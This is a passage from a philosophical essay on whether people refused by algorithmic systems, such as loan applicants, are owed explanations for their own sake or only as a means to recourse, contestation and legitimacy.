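The refusal is also correct, in that the lender applied a defensible cutoff to an accurate estimate, although with a 31% chance of default she would probably have repaid the loan. She can't learn this from a one-line letter, and she may well conclude that the lender took her for someone who doesn't pay her debts.

But her feelings are outcomes too. If the explained version is better only because the explanation calms her, then the explanation's value is instrumental, and a kind friend might have calmed her just as well. The story needs four different endings to separate these possibilities.

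| Ending | Is she at peace with the refusal? | Does she know the real reasons? | Did the lender give them to her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | No | No | No |
| False story: a friend invents a convincing reason | Yes | No | No |
| Leak: she happens to see the lender's file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explanation: the lender tells her why | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A friend tells the false story because the lender would be lying if it did, and lying is a separate wrong. Someone who thinks the false story is as good as the lender's explanation must believe that only peace of mind matters. Someone who prefers the leak to the false story believes that knowing the truth has value beyond the comfort it brings. If the explanation is better than the leak, even though she knows and feels the same in both cases, that can only be because the lender gave her its reasons. That value would be constitutive, because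 giving reasons would be part of treating her properly.

People's reactions to such a case are weak evidence about whether laypeople are owed transparency for its own sake. In real life nobody can be certain that a refusal is correct, and a company that won't give reasons may be hiding something. People who have dealt with such companies learn to distrust silence, and may still distrust it in a hypothetical case where the company has nothing to hide. Their feeling that the applicant has lost something could therefore be a habit formed in cases where explanations are useful.

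She could also lose something without being wronged. She might like to know who bought the flat, but nobody owes her the name. Anyone who argues that the lender owes her an explanation has to show why the lender, in particular, should provide it.

### Participation and actualization

In *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, Colaner gives three arguments that unexplainable systems can be dehumanising, from participation, knowledge and actualization, and presents each as compelling by itself. The abstract names the arguments without their premises, so the versions here are reconstructed from the names and from the works Colaner cites, which include Aristotle and Iris Marion Young's *Justice and the Politics of Difference*.

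The argument from participation might go like this:

1. A decision about someone's life dehumanises her if she has no part in it.
2. She can take part only if she can understand the grounds for the decision.
3. Nobody can understand the grounds on which an unexplainable system decides.
4. So unexplainable systems dehumanise the people they decide about, even when they decide correctly.

In the case of the unchangeable refusal, an explanation comes too late to give the applicant any influence. If taking part means having influence, the argument is a good reason for the lender to publish its criteria before people apply, but no reason to explain anything in the refusal letter. It applies to the letter only if taking part means something more like being a person the lender has to answer to. It then shows constitutive value, but as an argument from respect.

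The third premise also limits the argument to systems that nobody can explain. The hypothetical lender's formula has only three inputs, and an employee could explain it to the applicant in ten minutes. If the lender says nothing, it is choosing not to explain, which is arguably ruder than using a system it can't explain.

Actualization is the development and use of a person's capacities. On Aristotle's view, using one's reason is part of living well, not just a means to other ends. People reason partly to understand what shapes their lives and to decide how to respond. An unexplainable decision gives them nothing to reason about, so people who live under such decisions miss part of a good life.

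One unexplained letter is unlikely to stunt anyone. The argument is more convincing about a whole life in which the bank, the employer and the hospital all decide correctly but never give reasons. In that case, though, no single lender is responsible for the loss, so the applicant can't complain to this one about it. The value also may not be constitutive. If following the lender's reasons only gives her practice in reasoning, she could practise on something else.

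### Knowledge as a good in itself

Colaner's remaining argument, the argument from knowledge, has a long history in moral philosophy. W. D. Ross, an early twentieth-century British philosopher, held that knowledge, virtue and pleasure are good in themselves. As an ethical intuitionist, he also believed that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and doing good, which they can recognise without deriving them from a deeper principle. These duties are "prima facie", meaning that each gives a real reason to act even when a weightier duty overrides it. Robert Audi later tied Ross's list of duties to Immanuel Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means.

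An intuitionist can derive a duty of transparency from several of these duties together:

- sharing knowledge is a way of doing good, and people need knowledge to improve themselves;
- people have a duty to be truthful, and transparency requires true information;
- it is unjust to deprive people of knowledge;
- people who take on certain kinds of power implicitly promise to be open about how they use it.

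Most of this doesn't apply to the unchangeable refusal. The lender hasn't lied, and the applicant has no further use for a better credit record. Silence deprives her unjustly only if she had a claim to an explanation, which is what the argument was supposed to show. An implicit promise of openness is more plausible for a police force or a court than for a private lender. The remaining duty, to do good, applies only if knowing why she was refused is good for her even though she can't use the knowledge.

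Laypeople may well be owed transparency for its own sake. Ordish and colleagues take from the philosopher Peter Lipton the idea that the intrinsic good of explanation is understanding, which goes beyond knowing facts. The applicant already knows that the lender refused her, but not why. Lipton lists several things understanding might be, including knowing a thing's causes, seeing that it had to happen and seeing how it fits with other things. The lender's formula would show her that the refusal had to follow from her three numbers and a 10% cutoff, but not how the refusal fits with anything else. For example, it wouldn't explain why a missed payment counts for so much.

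Ordish and colleagues also draw a parallel with medical diagnoses that tell a patient little about what will happen to her and lead to no effective treatment. They think there is probably still some reason to value understanding her condition. This seems right, but the example doesn't isolate the value of understanding for its own sake, because a patient with a diagnosis can stop searching for one and perhaps stop blaming herself. Without those benefits, the remaining value is probably small, though plenty of people would still want to know.

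If knowledge is good in itself, the leak is better than the false story, but the explanation is no better than the leak, since the applicant ends up knowing the same things. On this argument, her knowledge has intrinsic value and the lender's explanation has only instrumental value. Intuitionists can accept this and say that transparency is good because it brings about something good in itself, but Colaner's conclusion needs more than that. One could reply that understanding is part of any successful explanation, but the leak would still be just as good.

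Another problem is that nearly everything in the lender's files is knowledge the applicant could gain, including the average debts of the other applicants, and nobody thinks the lender owes her that. The reasons she was refused are different because they are about her. If she isn't told them, she may go through life falsely believing that a lender once judged her likely to default. Knowing the truth about what has happened in one's own life is a better candidate for intrinsic value than knowledge in general.

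An intuitionist may say that some people have a stronger claim to transparency than others. Suppose a curious driver asks the police what might prevent their cameras from reading a number plate, and a defendant asks which inputs went into the score that rates her risk of reoffending. The police can reasonably refuse the driver, because the answer would help people evade the cameras. The defendant has a stronger claim because she may need the information to fight an unfair sentence. This argument is convincing, but it depends on the information being useful to her. If she could do nothing with it, her claim would be little stronger than the driver's.

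### Respect, dignity and giving an answer

An argument from respect explains why the reasons should come from the lender:

1. The lender has power over something important in the applicant's life.
2. Anyone who uses such power over a person who can weigh reasons should answer to her for how they use it.
3. Giving her the reasons is part of answering to her.
4. So a lender that withholds reasons it could give fails to respect her, whatever the outcome.

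If this argument is sound, the explanation is better than the leak, and its value is constitutive. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023) similarly argues that explaining is a moral duty that grows out of reciprocity between people, not only a right that one side can claim. In the loan example, the applicant had to open her finances to a stranger and account for each missed payment, while the lender sent back one line. That exchange was unequal whether or not the refusal was correct.

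"Dignity" can mean at least two things. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) separates inherent dignity, which everyone has whether or not anyone acknowledges it, from dignity as recognition, which requires respect for what is particular to each individual. A lender who gives an applicant no explanation can't take away her inherent dignity but may fail to acknowledge it. Recognising her dignity doesn't require deciding in her favour, so she can still have a claim to recognition when the lender is right to refuse her.

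An explanation may do little for recognition, however. The formula uses three numbers, and an honest letter would make plain that the lender would give the same reasons to anyone else who had them. Indignity was among the concerns people raised when Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) studied reactions to algorithmic decisions in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, and that title describes quite accurately what the lender did to the applicant. If the indignity is that the lender did not look at her as an individual, an explanation only reveals it. The remedy would be for somebody to consider whether the general rule fits her case. *The Right to be an Exception* is about this remedy, and it calls dignity too abstract to put into practice by itself.

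The second premise of the argument from respect also needs limits. A voter doesn't owe the losing candidate an explanation, and nobody has to give reasons for declining a date, though either decision can be crushing for the other person. The lender differs because it invited applications, required personal information and claims to judge everyone by a common standard. These seem like the right differences, but someone who doubts the conclusion could fairly say they were picked to fit it.

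Machine decisions raise a further difficulty. People who have to give reasons tend to decide more carefully, because they expect to face the recipient and their colleagues. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) points out that this can't work on a prediction algorithm, which feels no accountability and makes no use of an explanation generated afterwards. Better decisions are an instrumental benefit, so the test already excludes them. But a reason may be respectful partly because someone had it in mind when deciding and would have decided differently without it. An explanation that a tool writes afterwards may have no such connection to the decision. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) reports the criticism that methods for explaining opaque models after the fact merely supply rationalisations. An applicant who learned that her letter was a rationalisation would probably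 feel worse than if the lender had sent nothing.

If applicants are owed an explanation out of respect, the reasons have to be the real ones, the applicant has to be able to follow them, and somebody at the lender has to stand behind them. Selbst and Barocas complained that treating explanation as an inherent good offers little guidance on what to explain. Their complaint holds for the argument from knowledge, but less so for the argument from respect.

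### The harm of not being able to make sense of it

A newer argument is that leaving people without an explanation can harm them. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, call this hermeneutic harm and define it as pain that comes from a "prolonged inability to make sense of an event" in one's life. It is a secondary harm, meaning that it comes from trying to deal with an earlier event. A mugging is a primary harm, and the trauma that follows is a secondary one. The earlier event doesn't have to be harmful, as long as it is jarring enough.

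They base the idea on psychological research into how people cope with unexpected events. When people's account of an event clashes with their general expectations about how life goes, they can revise either one. The refused applicant might have expected that anyone who means to repay can get a loan. She could revise her account and decide that the lender must have mixed her up with someone else, or she could revise her expectations and accept that one year of credit history doesn't count for much. If neither works, the harm lies in her continuing struggle to make sense of the refusal.

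Two of their invented cases show how a company can leave someone in this position. In the first, an AI system rejects a highly qualified man's job application, and nobody at the company can say why. In the second, a bank's AI system rejects a small business owner's loan application, and the bank emails her a huge data file that it can use to check its own standards but that she can't open. She then meets the bank's IT team, who can describe many of the model's features and thresholds but can't tell her how any part of her application affected the result.

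By the outcomes-fixed test, this argument relies on a hidden benefit, because it values an explanation as a means of preventing pain, which is an outcome. Rebera and colleagues make this clear when they say that the truth of an account is of secondary importance for making sense of things, provided that the account is coherent and fits the person's other beliefs. Even attributing an event to bad luck may be enough. The false story would therefore serve the applicant about as well as the lender's explanation.

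It is unclear how common the harm is. Rebera and colleagues' cases about AI are fictional, and their real examples are much graver than a loan decision. One is a study of people whose relatives had been murdered, in which a lack of information from the justice system prolonged their grief. Another is the testimony of Babalwa Mhlauli to South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that she wanted to forgive her father's killers but didn't know who they were. Rebera and colleagues accept that people brush off countless minor harms. Explanations also don't always help, since a bad one may show someone how little of the decision she can understand.

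In Rebera and colleagues' third case, a bank manager invites the business owner to her office, explains the refusal using the details of the application, answers every objection and suggests other ways to get credit. The owner still doesn't get the loan, but she leaves feeling that the bank takes her seriously. Rebera and colleagues treat the explanation as a mark of respect as well as a way to help her understand the refusal. They doubt that an AI system could give such an explanation in the same way, since it might produce the right words without sincerity.

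The respect in this case could have value apart from any pain it prevents, but a worrying possibility is that an explanation could prevent pain without showing respect. Rebera and colleagues say that the owner might be able to make sense of the refusal even if she thinks the bank's criteria are objectively unfair. If she is right, a designer who aimed only at preventing hermeneutic harm would have helped the bank reconcile her to an unfair decision. Rebera and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that explaining a discriminatory decision clearly doesn't make it less discriminatory.

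### The view that explanation is only ever a means

Several philosophers deny that explainability should count as a value in itself. Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explanation needs and ethical demands* that it is a means to certain ends. They consider "good AI is explainable AI" too general, because explanations are not always useful, appropriate or even wanted. They also say that anyone who claims users need explanations should specify which need they mean and how an explanation would meet it.

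*Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI* (Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi, 2024), an earlier conference paper, sorts these purposes into groups. Some are functional, such as debugging. Others are social or economic, such as explaining a robot's awkward behaviour to the people around it. The rest are normative, which includes both meeting legal requirements and respecting ethical values. The paper's example is a lender that gives reasons for rejecting a loan so that the applicant can contest the decision.

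The applicant whose refusal cannot be changed has nothing to contest, so an explanation cannot serve that purpose for her. The paper also lists respecting an ethical value alongside debugging, but the two differ in kind. An engineer who uses an explanation to fix a system ends up with a repaired system, which she could have got in another way. When a lender respects the applicant by answering to her, the answering is part of the respect, and a lender that looked for an easier way to get the same result would have misunderstood what it was doing. To that extent, the paper's list leaves room for explanations to have constitutive value, even though the paper treats all explainability as instrumental.

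The fact that explanations are sometimes pointless does not show that they are only ever means. Korsgaard's frying pan example shows that whether something is valuable for its own sake can depend on circumstances. An explanation might be valuable for its own sake when a lender turns someone down and worth nothing when a music app picks the next song. Alpsancar and colleagues have a good case against the view that every explanation of every system is good, but it is weaker against the view that certain people owe certain others an answer.

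Their demand to specify the need is fair, though, and defenders of intrinsic value often fail to meet it. If the applicant needs to understand what happened, a clear written account is enough, whoever writes it. If she needs the lender to acknowledge her, the account has to come from the lender, and having someone listen to her objections may matter more than getting every number. If she needs peace of mind, she may be better off without the numbers.

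Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objected to the general demand that AI systems be explicable. As Alpsancar and colleagues summarise his case, he thinks the decision needs explaining, rather than the process by which a system reached it. This is mostly right for a loan refusal that the applicant cannot change, because she wants to know why the lender turned her down and has no interest in log-odds. But when a formula decides by itself, the grounds for the decision are whatever the formula used. If the lender gave her some other justification, even a sound one, it would be explaining why the decision was acceptable, not why it was made.

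He also points out that many AI systems carry so little risk that it makes no sense to demand explanations from them. This is consistent with the argument from respect, which applies only where someone has power over something important. The duty to explain can depend on the stakes without being based on consequences. Breaking a promise, for example, is worse when more depends on it, but it can be wrong even when it does no damage.

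His remaining doubt is about high-risk uses. People turn to machine learning because they don't know which factors matter, so he thinks it is contradictory to require that the system's decisions be explicable. This is too strong, since researchers sometimes find out afterwards which factors a model used, as they did with creatinine and cardiac arrest. *On the ethical and epistemological utility of explicable AI* (2022) argues against such critics that explicable systems in medicine improve contact between patients and doctors and help science to advance. Those benefits are instrumental, so they can't show that a patient has a claim to an explanation for its own sake. If such a claim exists and a system really can't meet it, perhaps a hospital or lender shouldn't let that system make the decision. Robbins would see this as a serious loss, and sometimes it would be.

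Alpsancar and colleagues agree with much of this but think Robbins is wrong to sort decisions into those that need explaining and those that don't, because whether an explanation is needed depends on the people and the setting. In the loan example, the same formula could refuse two people, one of whom helped to write it and could work out the reasons without an explanation.

### Why laypeople in particular?

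None of the arguments depends on how much technical knowledge a person has. The argument from respect is about having power over someone, the argument from participation is about being the subject of a decision, and knowledge and actualization are good for anybody. Suppose the applicant whose refusal cannot be changed builds credit models for a living. She may guess the lender's reasons more quickly, and she would find the data file easier to use. But if the lender owes an answer to an applicant who knows nothing about statistics, it owes her one too.

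Some laypeople have no such claim to transparency. A man who reads about the lender in a newspaper and is curious about its formula has never applied for a loan, and the lender has no power over him. He has only the interest in knowledge that everybody has. The argument from respect applies to decision subjects. Many of them are laypeople, which is probably why the two groups are so easily confused.

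Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, assigns the values nearly the other way round. Cheon treats making algorithms explicable as a prima facie duty with two purposes. Explanations support warranted trust (trust based on good grounds) in people who receive decisions, and enhance the autonomy of people who make them. Warranted trust looks at least partly like a means to something else, while acting on one's own judgement is often valuable for its own sake. The doctor who defers to an opaque model and can't tell her patient why can complain that she isn't acting on her own judgement.

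A lack of expertise still makes two differences. It changes what counts as an answer, because a layperson can't use a data file the lender sends her. It also makes her more dependent on the lender, because an expert can often work out the reasons from published documentation, while a layperson needs someone to explain them. Her claim has the same basis as the expert's, but she loses more if the lender ignores it.

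The claim that transparency has instrumental value for experts and intrinsic value for laypeople must therefore be about roles. An auditor needs to understand a lender's formula to do her job, and the lender doesn't disrespect her as a person if it finds a better way to catch the formula's errors. When she applies for a loan herself, she has whatever claim to transparency any other applicant has. The arguments also aren't specific to AI. A loan officer who rejects an applicant on a hunch and won't discuss it fails her in the same way as a lender that cites a formula instead of explaining its decision, and perhaps more so, because he could have explained his.

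The test can't show how much weight such a claim has. The unchangeable refusal removes every benefit of an explanation but also almost every drawback of giving one, so even a slight reason is enough to justify writing the letter. Suppose instead that the lender's formula refuses 400 of every 1,000 applicants and that the lender tells each of them why. An opaque model would approve 20 of those 400 with no additional defaults, but the lender could give the other 380 no reasons. An applicant who knew only that she was one of the 400 would have to choose between a certain explanation and a one-in-twenty chance of a loan. Anyone who thinks the lender must keep its formula has to believe that an explanation is worth at least as much to her as that chance, or that she has a right to the explanation whatever it is worth. The arguments from knowledge and respect give a reason to count the explanation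 in her favor, but they don't show how much it should count.

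## Identifying what people affected by a decision can do with an explanation

Few refused applicants face a decision that nobody can change. Most will need credit again, and some have mistakes in their records, so an explanation can be useful to them. An auditor can use an explanation to get a faulty formula corrected for everyone, but an applicant, who has no access to the formula, can only use it to change her own circumstances, object to the decision, or join others in pressuring the lender and its regulator.

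People affected by a decision can seek recourse, which means changing their situation to get a different decision next time, or contestation, which means challenging the decision as mistaken or unfair. The two are easy to confuse because both can get a rejected applicant a loan. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts the lender's rule and tries to satisfy it, while one who contests the refusal says that the lender applied the rule wrongly or shouldn't have the rule at all.

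### Speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them for "informed self-advocacy". This means being able to have a say in the rules, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these things. Washington, D.C. fired some teachers based on scores from a complex, secret model, and the teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why.

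Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To count as a right, the limit has to pass three tests:

1. It protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat.
2. It protects that interest better than the alternatives would.
3. It comes at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.

People's interest in self-advocacy matters in hierarchies they can't realistically avoid, such as courts and welfare offices. People at the top make the rules without knowing much about the lives of the people below, so the people below need some way to correct them. Fairness also depends on self-advocacy. Most people think it is legitimate to punish someone only if she had a real chance to obey the law, which she didn't have if she couldn't find out what the law was.

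For the second test, Vredenburgh has to show that people need explanations and not just evidence that something is wrong. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, took a personality test for each, and was rejected every time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. So evidence was enough for Behm, but it probably wouldn't have been for an applicant whose father wasn't a lawyer. Someone who hears that she lost a job because of her credit score can't easily object unless she also knows that the employer uses credit scores to measure trustworthiness, because only then can she argue that they measure it badly.

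The kind of explanation people need depends on what they will use it for. They need causal explanations to plan, because these tell them what someone generally has to do to get a certain result. Holding a decision-maker to account, or having a useful say in a new rule, requires normative explanations, which state the rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate.

Vredenburgh's causal explanations describe what leads people to repay loans and which of those causes the lender considers. One reason to use them instead of the counterfactuals that a lender might generate from its formula is to prevent gaming. If a ranking of universities counts recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, a university can build a gym and rise in the ranking without making its students better off.

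The third test is about cost. Explanations tailored to each person would be expensive, but general ones might be useless. She proposes that decision-makers state their rules in general terms and provide experts and advocates who help people use those rules for free. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Before the change, they could have called a caseworker to find out which form or signature was missing.

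Knowing the general rule behind a decision can be enough for people to find a mistake in their own case. An algorithm that the Australian government used to detect overpaid benefits assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earns A$26,000 in six months and claims benefits for the other six. The algorithm would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work. After public campaigns publicized this method, people could correct their own debt notices without anyone explaining those notices to them.

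That worked because the rule was simple. A general rule only roughly describes a very complex model, so an applicant might satisfy the rule and still be refused. Vredenburgh accepts this, and she thinks the right to explanation sometimes rules out using an opaque model if the system imposes serious harms or withholds things people are entitled to. If the system distributes benefits, such as jobs, a vaguer explanation may be enough, provided it leaves all competitors equally well informed.

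On this argument, explanations are valuable as a means to self-advocacy, and she says that a false explanation is useless or even harmful. If every decision were correct and fair, nobody would need to hold the lender to account, although applicants would still need to know its rules to plan. The woman whose refusal nobody can change would get little from an explanation on these grounds. But self-advocacy matters for more than its results. A competition can be unfair because some competitors had no way to learn the rules, even if the best candidate wins, so self-advocacy is part of what makes an institution fair.

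Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Vredenburgh's argument is open to similar doubt wherever something else would protect people equally well. If a free advocate could get every mistake corrected without telling the applicant anything, she would no longer have a claim to an explanation on grounds of accountability, though she might still have one because she needs to plan.

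### Shaping one's own life

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, focuses on planning and argues that opacity is harmful even when a system makes extremely good decisions. He defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outputs. Roughly, a factor is a cause of an output if changing it, while leaving the other causes alone, would change the output or its probability. Knowing the causes of an output therefore means knowing how to get a different one, and someone who faces an opaque system lacks this knowledge by definition.

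Vaassen imagines a system, GOV-1, that evaluates every application for a government job. It picks better candidates than any team of people or any rival algorithm. Rejected applicants can have their applications reviewed by a non-AI system, the government takes responsibility for errors, and the public trusts GOV-1. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether studying abroad, working for higher grades or keeping her role in the student union would improve her chances. Without knowing this, she also can't decide how much of the rest of her life to give up for the job.

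The example keeps the quality of the decisions fixed, but not the outcomes of people's lives. A student who knew what GOV-1 rewards might get a job she would otherwise miss, which would be an instrumental benefit. To see whether understanding has any other value, suppose an adviser who knows how GOV-1 works tells the student exactly what to do but never says why. She obeys and gets the same job she would have got with a full explanation. If her life is still worse in some way, it is because she never weighed the job against the other things she wanted. Understanding would then have constitutive value, as part of running her own life.

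Vaassen's argument supports both readings. He mostly writes about people's ability to affect outcomes, which makes explanation a means to an end. But he also wants people to be able to weigh a career against having a family, seeing friends or learning the sitar, which they couldn't do if an adviser only gave them orders. On either reading, the argument applies only if the person still has something to decide, so it gives a lender no reason to explain a refusal to someone who will never apply for anything again.

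The argument also applies to human decisions, since a hiring committee that hides its criteria does the same damage. The amount of damage probably depends on how many other employers there are. GOV-1 is a particularly bad case because it controls every job in government. Vredenburgh similarly argues that if banks had to use several different credit scoring models, personal explanations of any one of them would matter less.

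Vaassen wants the student to know which inputs change GOV-1's output, while Vredenburgh would tell her what makes people good at government work. If GOV-1 rewards something that seems irrelevant, only Vaassen's explanation will help her get the job. But if everyone gets that explanation, students may acquire whatever GOV-1 rewards without becoming better candidates, and GOV-1 may no longer be the best way to choose between them. Transparency could therefore make GOV-1 less accurate than the example assumes.

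Vaassen wants explanations to include only patterns that hold across many cases. Applicants need to know if GOV-1 almost never accepts people without a university degree. They don't need to know if leaving numbers out of a Twitter handle adds 0.02% to the chances of white women with foreign law degrees and does nothing for anybody else. Applicants also need several options for what to change, because a change that is small for one person can be impossible for another. One family might find it easier to earn more than to move to a new neighbourhood, while another might find moving easier.

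Timing is just as important. Students choose their courses years before they apply for jobs, so an explanation in a rejection letter comes too late for much of their planning. Vaassen's account allows explanations of decisions that nobody has made yet, such as telling a student she would be rejected this year because she hasn't finished her degree.

### When advice hides a mistake

In the worked case, suppose the two missed payments on the refused applicant's record belong to someone else with the same name. The lender tells her, truthfully, that she would have got the loan if her debts had been 10% of her income. This gives her something to work towards, but it doesn't mention the missed payments, so she has no reason to suspect a mistake. She may spend years cutting her debts from 45% of her income to 10%, when with a correct record she would only have to reach 40%.

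An explanation can be accurate and useful for recourse but almost useless for contesting a decision. To find a mistake in a lender's decision, a loan applicant needs to see the facts the lender used about her and where it got them. She also needs someone with the power to correct the record and reconsider the decision. Vredenburgh points out that people need both an explanation, to know whether they should appeal, and an appeals process that can overturn the decision.

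Correcting the record wouldn't get her the loan straight away, since her debts would still be too high. She might then contest the rule itself. For example, someone who really did miss two payments might object that the formula counts a payment missed five years ago as heavily as one missed last month. A list of their inputs wouldn't help them make this objection, because the inputs and the calculation could both be correct. They would need to know why the lender ignores the dates of missed payments.

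Recourse also requires the rule to stay the same long enough for the applicant to act on it. If she takes three years to reduce her debts and the lender replaces its formula after two, advice that was true when she got it will be no use by the time she has followed it. A lender that offers this kind of advice should say how long it expects the advice to hold.

### Answering to the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power instead of from what an applicant needs. He defines power over others as the ability to shape their prospects, options or attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. AI lets fewer people exercise more of this power. For example, COMPAS is a secret tool that informs decisions in the United States about whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that owns COMPAS could affect these decisions in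 dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Except when the moral stakes are overwhelming, people may exercise power only if they follow proper procedures (legitimacy) and have the right to exercise it (authority). Good results are not enough.
2. Power can't meet these standards unless reasonably competent members of the community are able to find out whether it does.
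3. They can find out only if the people in power are able to explain their decision-making.
4. So people who govern by means of AI owe the community explanations.

The second step, which Lazar calls the publicity requirement, is the controversial one. An earlier draft of the paper, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defends it with a story about a town that uses a computer to choose 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. A constable orders a resident to pick up litter that she didn't drop. He is a constable, but he can't prove it and she can't check. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority over her.

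The draft also argues that people lack equality if they can't tell whether those in power treat them as equals, because a social relation consists partly in how the people in it understand it. This argument is less convincing than the story about the constables. An employee whose company secretly pays everyone by the same fair scale gets fair pay, even if she can't know it. Her relationship with the company lacks something, but it seems too strong to say that it lacks equality altogether.

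Lazar's argument is meant to hold even if outcomes are perfect. He says people have a good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. If publicity is part of legitimacy, and power exercised through AI can't be public unless somebody can explain it, then the availability of explanations has constitutive value, as part of what makes that power legitimate. Of the three arguments, this one most clearly supports the view that laypeople's claim to transparency doesn't depend on what they could gain from it.

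However, affected people have this claim to an explanation mainly as citizens. Lazar thinks that officials owe explanations to the people they make decisions about, but primarily to the whole political community. Officials therefore don't have to explain every decision, as long as they could if asked. If openness would let people cheat, or would help an enemy in wartime, officials can explain themselves privately to the public's representatives. They could therefore fulfill the duty Lazar describes without telling a person why she didn't get her benefits.

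The argument is also weaker for banks than for governments. Lazar distinguishes between public bodies that act in the community's name, companies that act on its behalf, such as platforms that enforce copyright law, and companies that only have its permission to operate. An ordinary lender seems to fall into the last group. It would have to show that it is authorised to lend, but Lazar says standards of fair procedure may not apply to such companies. A welfare office would have to show much more, including its rules, the evidence it relies on, who is responsible, and whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed a decision.

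### Explaining a decision or justifying a system

Vredenburgh and Lazar both accept that explaining the general rules or the whole system can often replace a personal explanation. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò want organisations to disclose an algorithm's goal, how its designers made that goal measurable, how well the algorithm performs and how consistently it applies its rules. In 2024 Buijsman proposed adding information about the people and procedures around the algorithm, such as whether staff oversight works and whether people can get mistakes corrected. This would require the lender to publish much of the auditor's file. An applicant could then see whether the formula rejects too many people like her, which an explanation of her own case would not show.

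Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, argues in *Beyond Transparency* (2025) that explaining individual decisions can make people more dependent. She accepts that a correct counterfactual gives people more power to get what they want, but argues that it also gives the state more power over them. She imagines a child protection agency whose algorithm tells parents what they would have to change to get their child back, which might include giving up alcohol, getting psychiatric treatment or moving house. The parents can hardly refuse, they can't see why these changes matter, and whoever decided which changes to list now influences how they live. Like Selbst and Barocas, Pamuk also objects that such advice shifts responsibility onto the people who receive it.

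In her view, publishing technical details doesn't solve the problem, because laypeople need experts to interpret them, and those experts often work for the companies that build the systems. She recommends a system-level justification, which explains why it is acceptable to use a system at all. Officials would have to defend the system's purpose, what they chose to optimise and how well it works, and say who gains and who loses. The public would then judge their answers by political as well as legal standards.

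Pamuk's most persuasive example against individual explanations is a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. The department uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and revokes the visas of students whose posts fit that description. If the department told a student which phrases led it to revoke her visa, other students would learn to avoid those phrases, so the better the explanation worked as recourse, the more it would restrict what students say. Pamuk would instead ask the department how it defined support for terrorism, whether it treated all terrorist groups alike, and how many visas it would wrongly revoke to avoid missing one real sympathiser.

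Her example of a successful justification comes from Britain, where the government cancelled school exams during the Covid-19 pandemic and predicted A-level grades with an algorithm that didn't use machine learning and relied partly on each school's past results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. From a counterfactual explanation, such a student would have learned that she needed to rank higher in her school. The government instead explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, so people could see which choices had hurt these students and who had made them. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned. According to Pamuk, the algorithm was legal and would have met Lazar's procedural standards.

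It is hard to know how much the justification contributed, because the grades themselves gave many families a reason to protest. The students also all had the same complaint at once. People whom a lender refuses in different months don't know about each other, and publishing the lender's aims might not bring them together. Pamuk accepts that justifications help only where the public is paying attention and can punish officials.

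Her claim about dependence also needs qualification. Parents who have lost a child to the state depend on the agency whether or not it explains itself, and without an explanation they have to guess what it wants. The objection is strongest when officials offer a single path and don't say how they chose it. Pamuk says the problem might disappear if an explanation could list every possible path. The lender could do this by publishing its formula, which would let an applicant try any combination of debts, missed payments and years of history. For a complex model, someone will have to choose which options to show, and Pamuk is right that this person gains power over the applicant.

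Buijsman objected in 2026 that system-level information does not let a person challenge the reasoning in her own case. Whether that matters depends on where the mistake is. In Australia the mistake was in the rule, and people knew their own earnings, so learning the rule was enough. The applicant whose record included someone else's missed payments could read the lender's formula, its aims and its error rates for every group without discovering that her record was wrong. But correcting her record would not help people the lender refuses because its cutoff is too strict. She would need both a public justification and an explanation of her own case to know whether the lender had treated her fairly.

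### What each use requires

- For planning, people need the general rule and the few factors that matter in almost every case, early enough to act on them.
- For recourse, an applicant needs several changes that would have altered the decision and that she could realistically make, along with some assurance that the rule will still apply once she has made them.
- To contest a mistake in her own case, she needs the facts the lender used, their sources and the rule it applied to them. She also needs someone who can reverse the decision and, if necessary, free help in making her case.
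- To contest the rule, she needs the lender's reasons for it and evidence of how it affects different groups, and there has to be a body with the power to change it.
- To judge a system as citizens, people need to know its purpose, its performance, who gains and loses by it, and which officials are responsible. They also need a public forum in which those officials have to answer.

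## Finding out what laypeople value

The arguments from respect and legitimacy are about what lenders and governments owe people, so they could be sound even if most laypeople cared little about explanations. But the claim that laypeople value transparency for its own sake is partly about their attitudes, which researchers can study by asking them.

The easiest method is to ask people to rate how important an explanation is. People can give a high rating without giving anything up, so ratings reveal little about what they would sacrifice for an explanation. Researchers can measure how much people value an explanation by making them choose between it and something else they want. To learn why people value it, researchers can interview them or have them debate the question for several days, but such studies are small, and people don't always know their own reasons.

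### Rating the importance of an explanation

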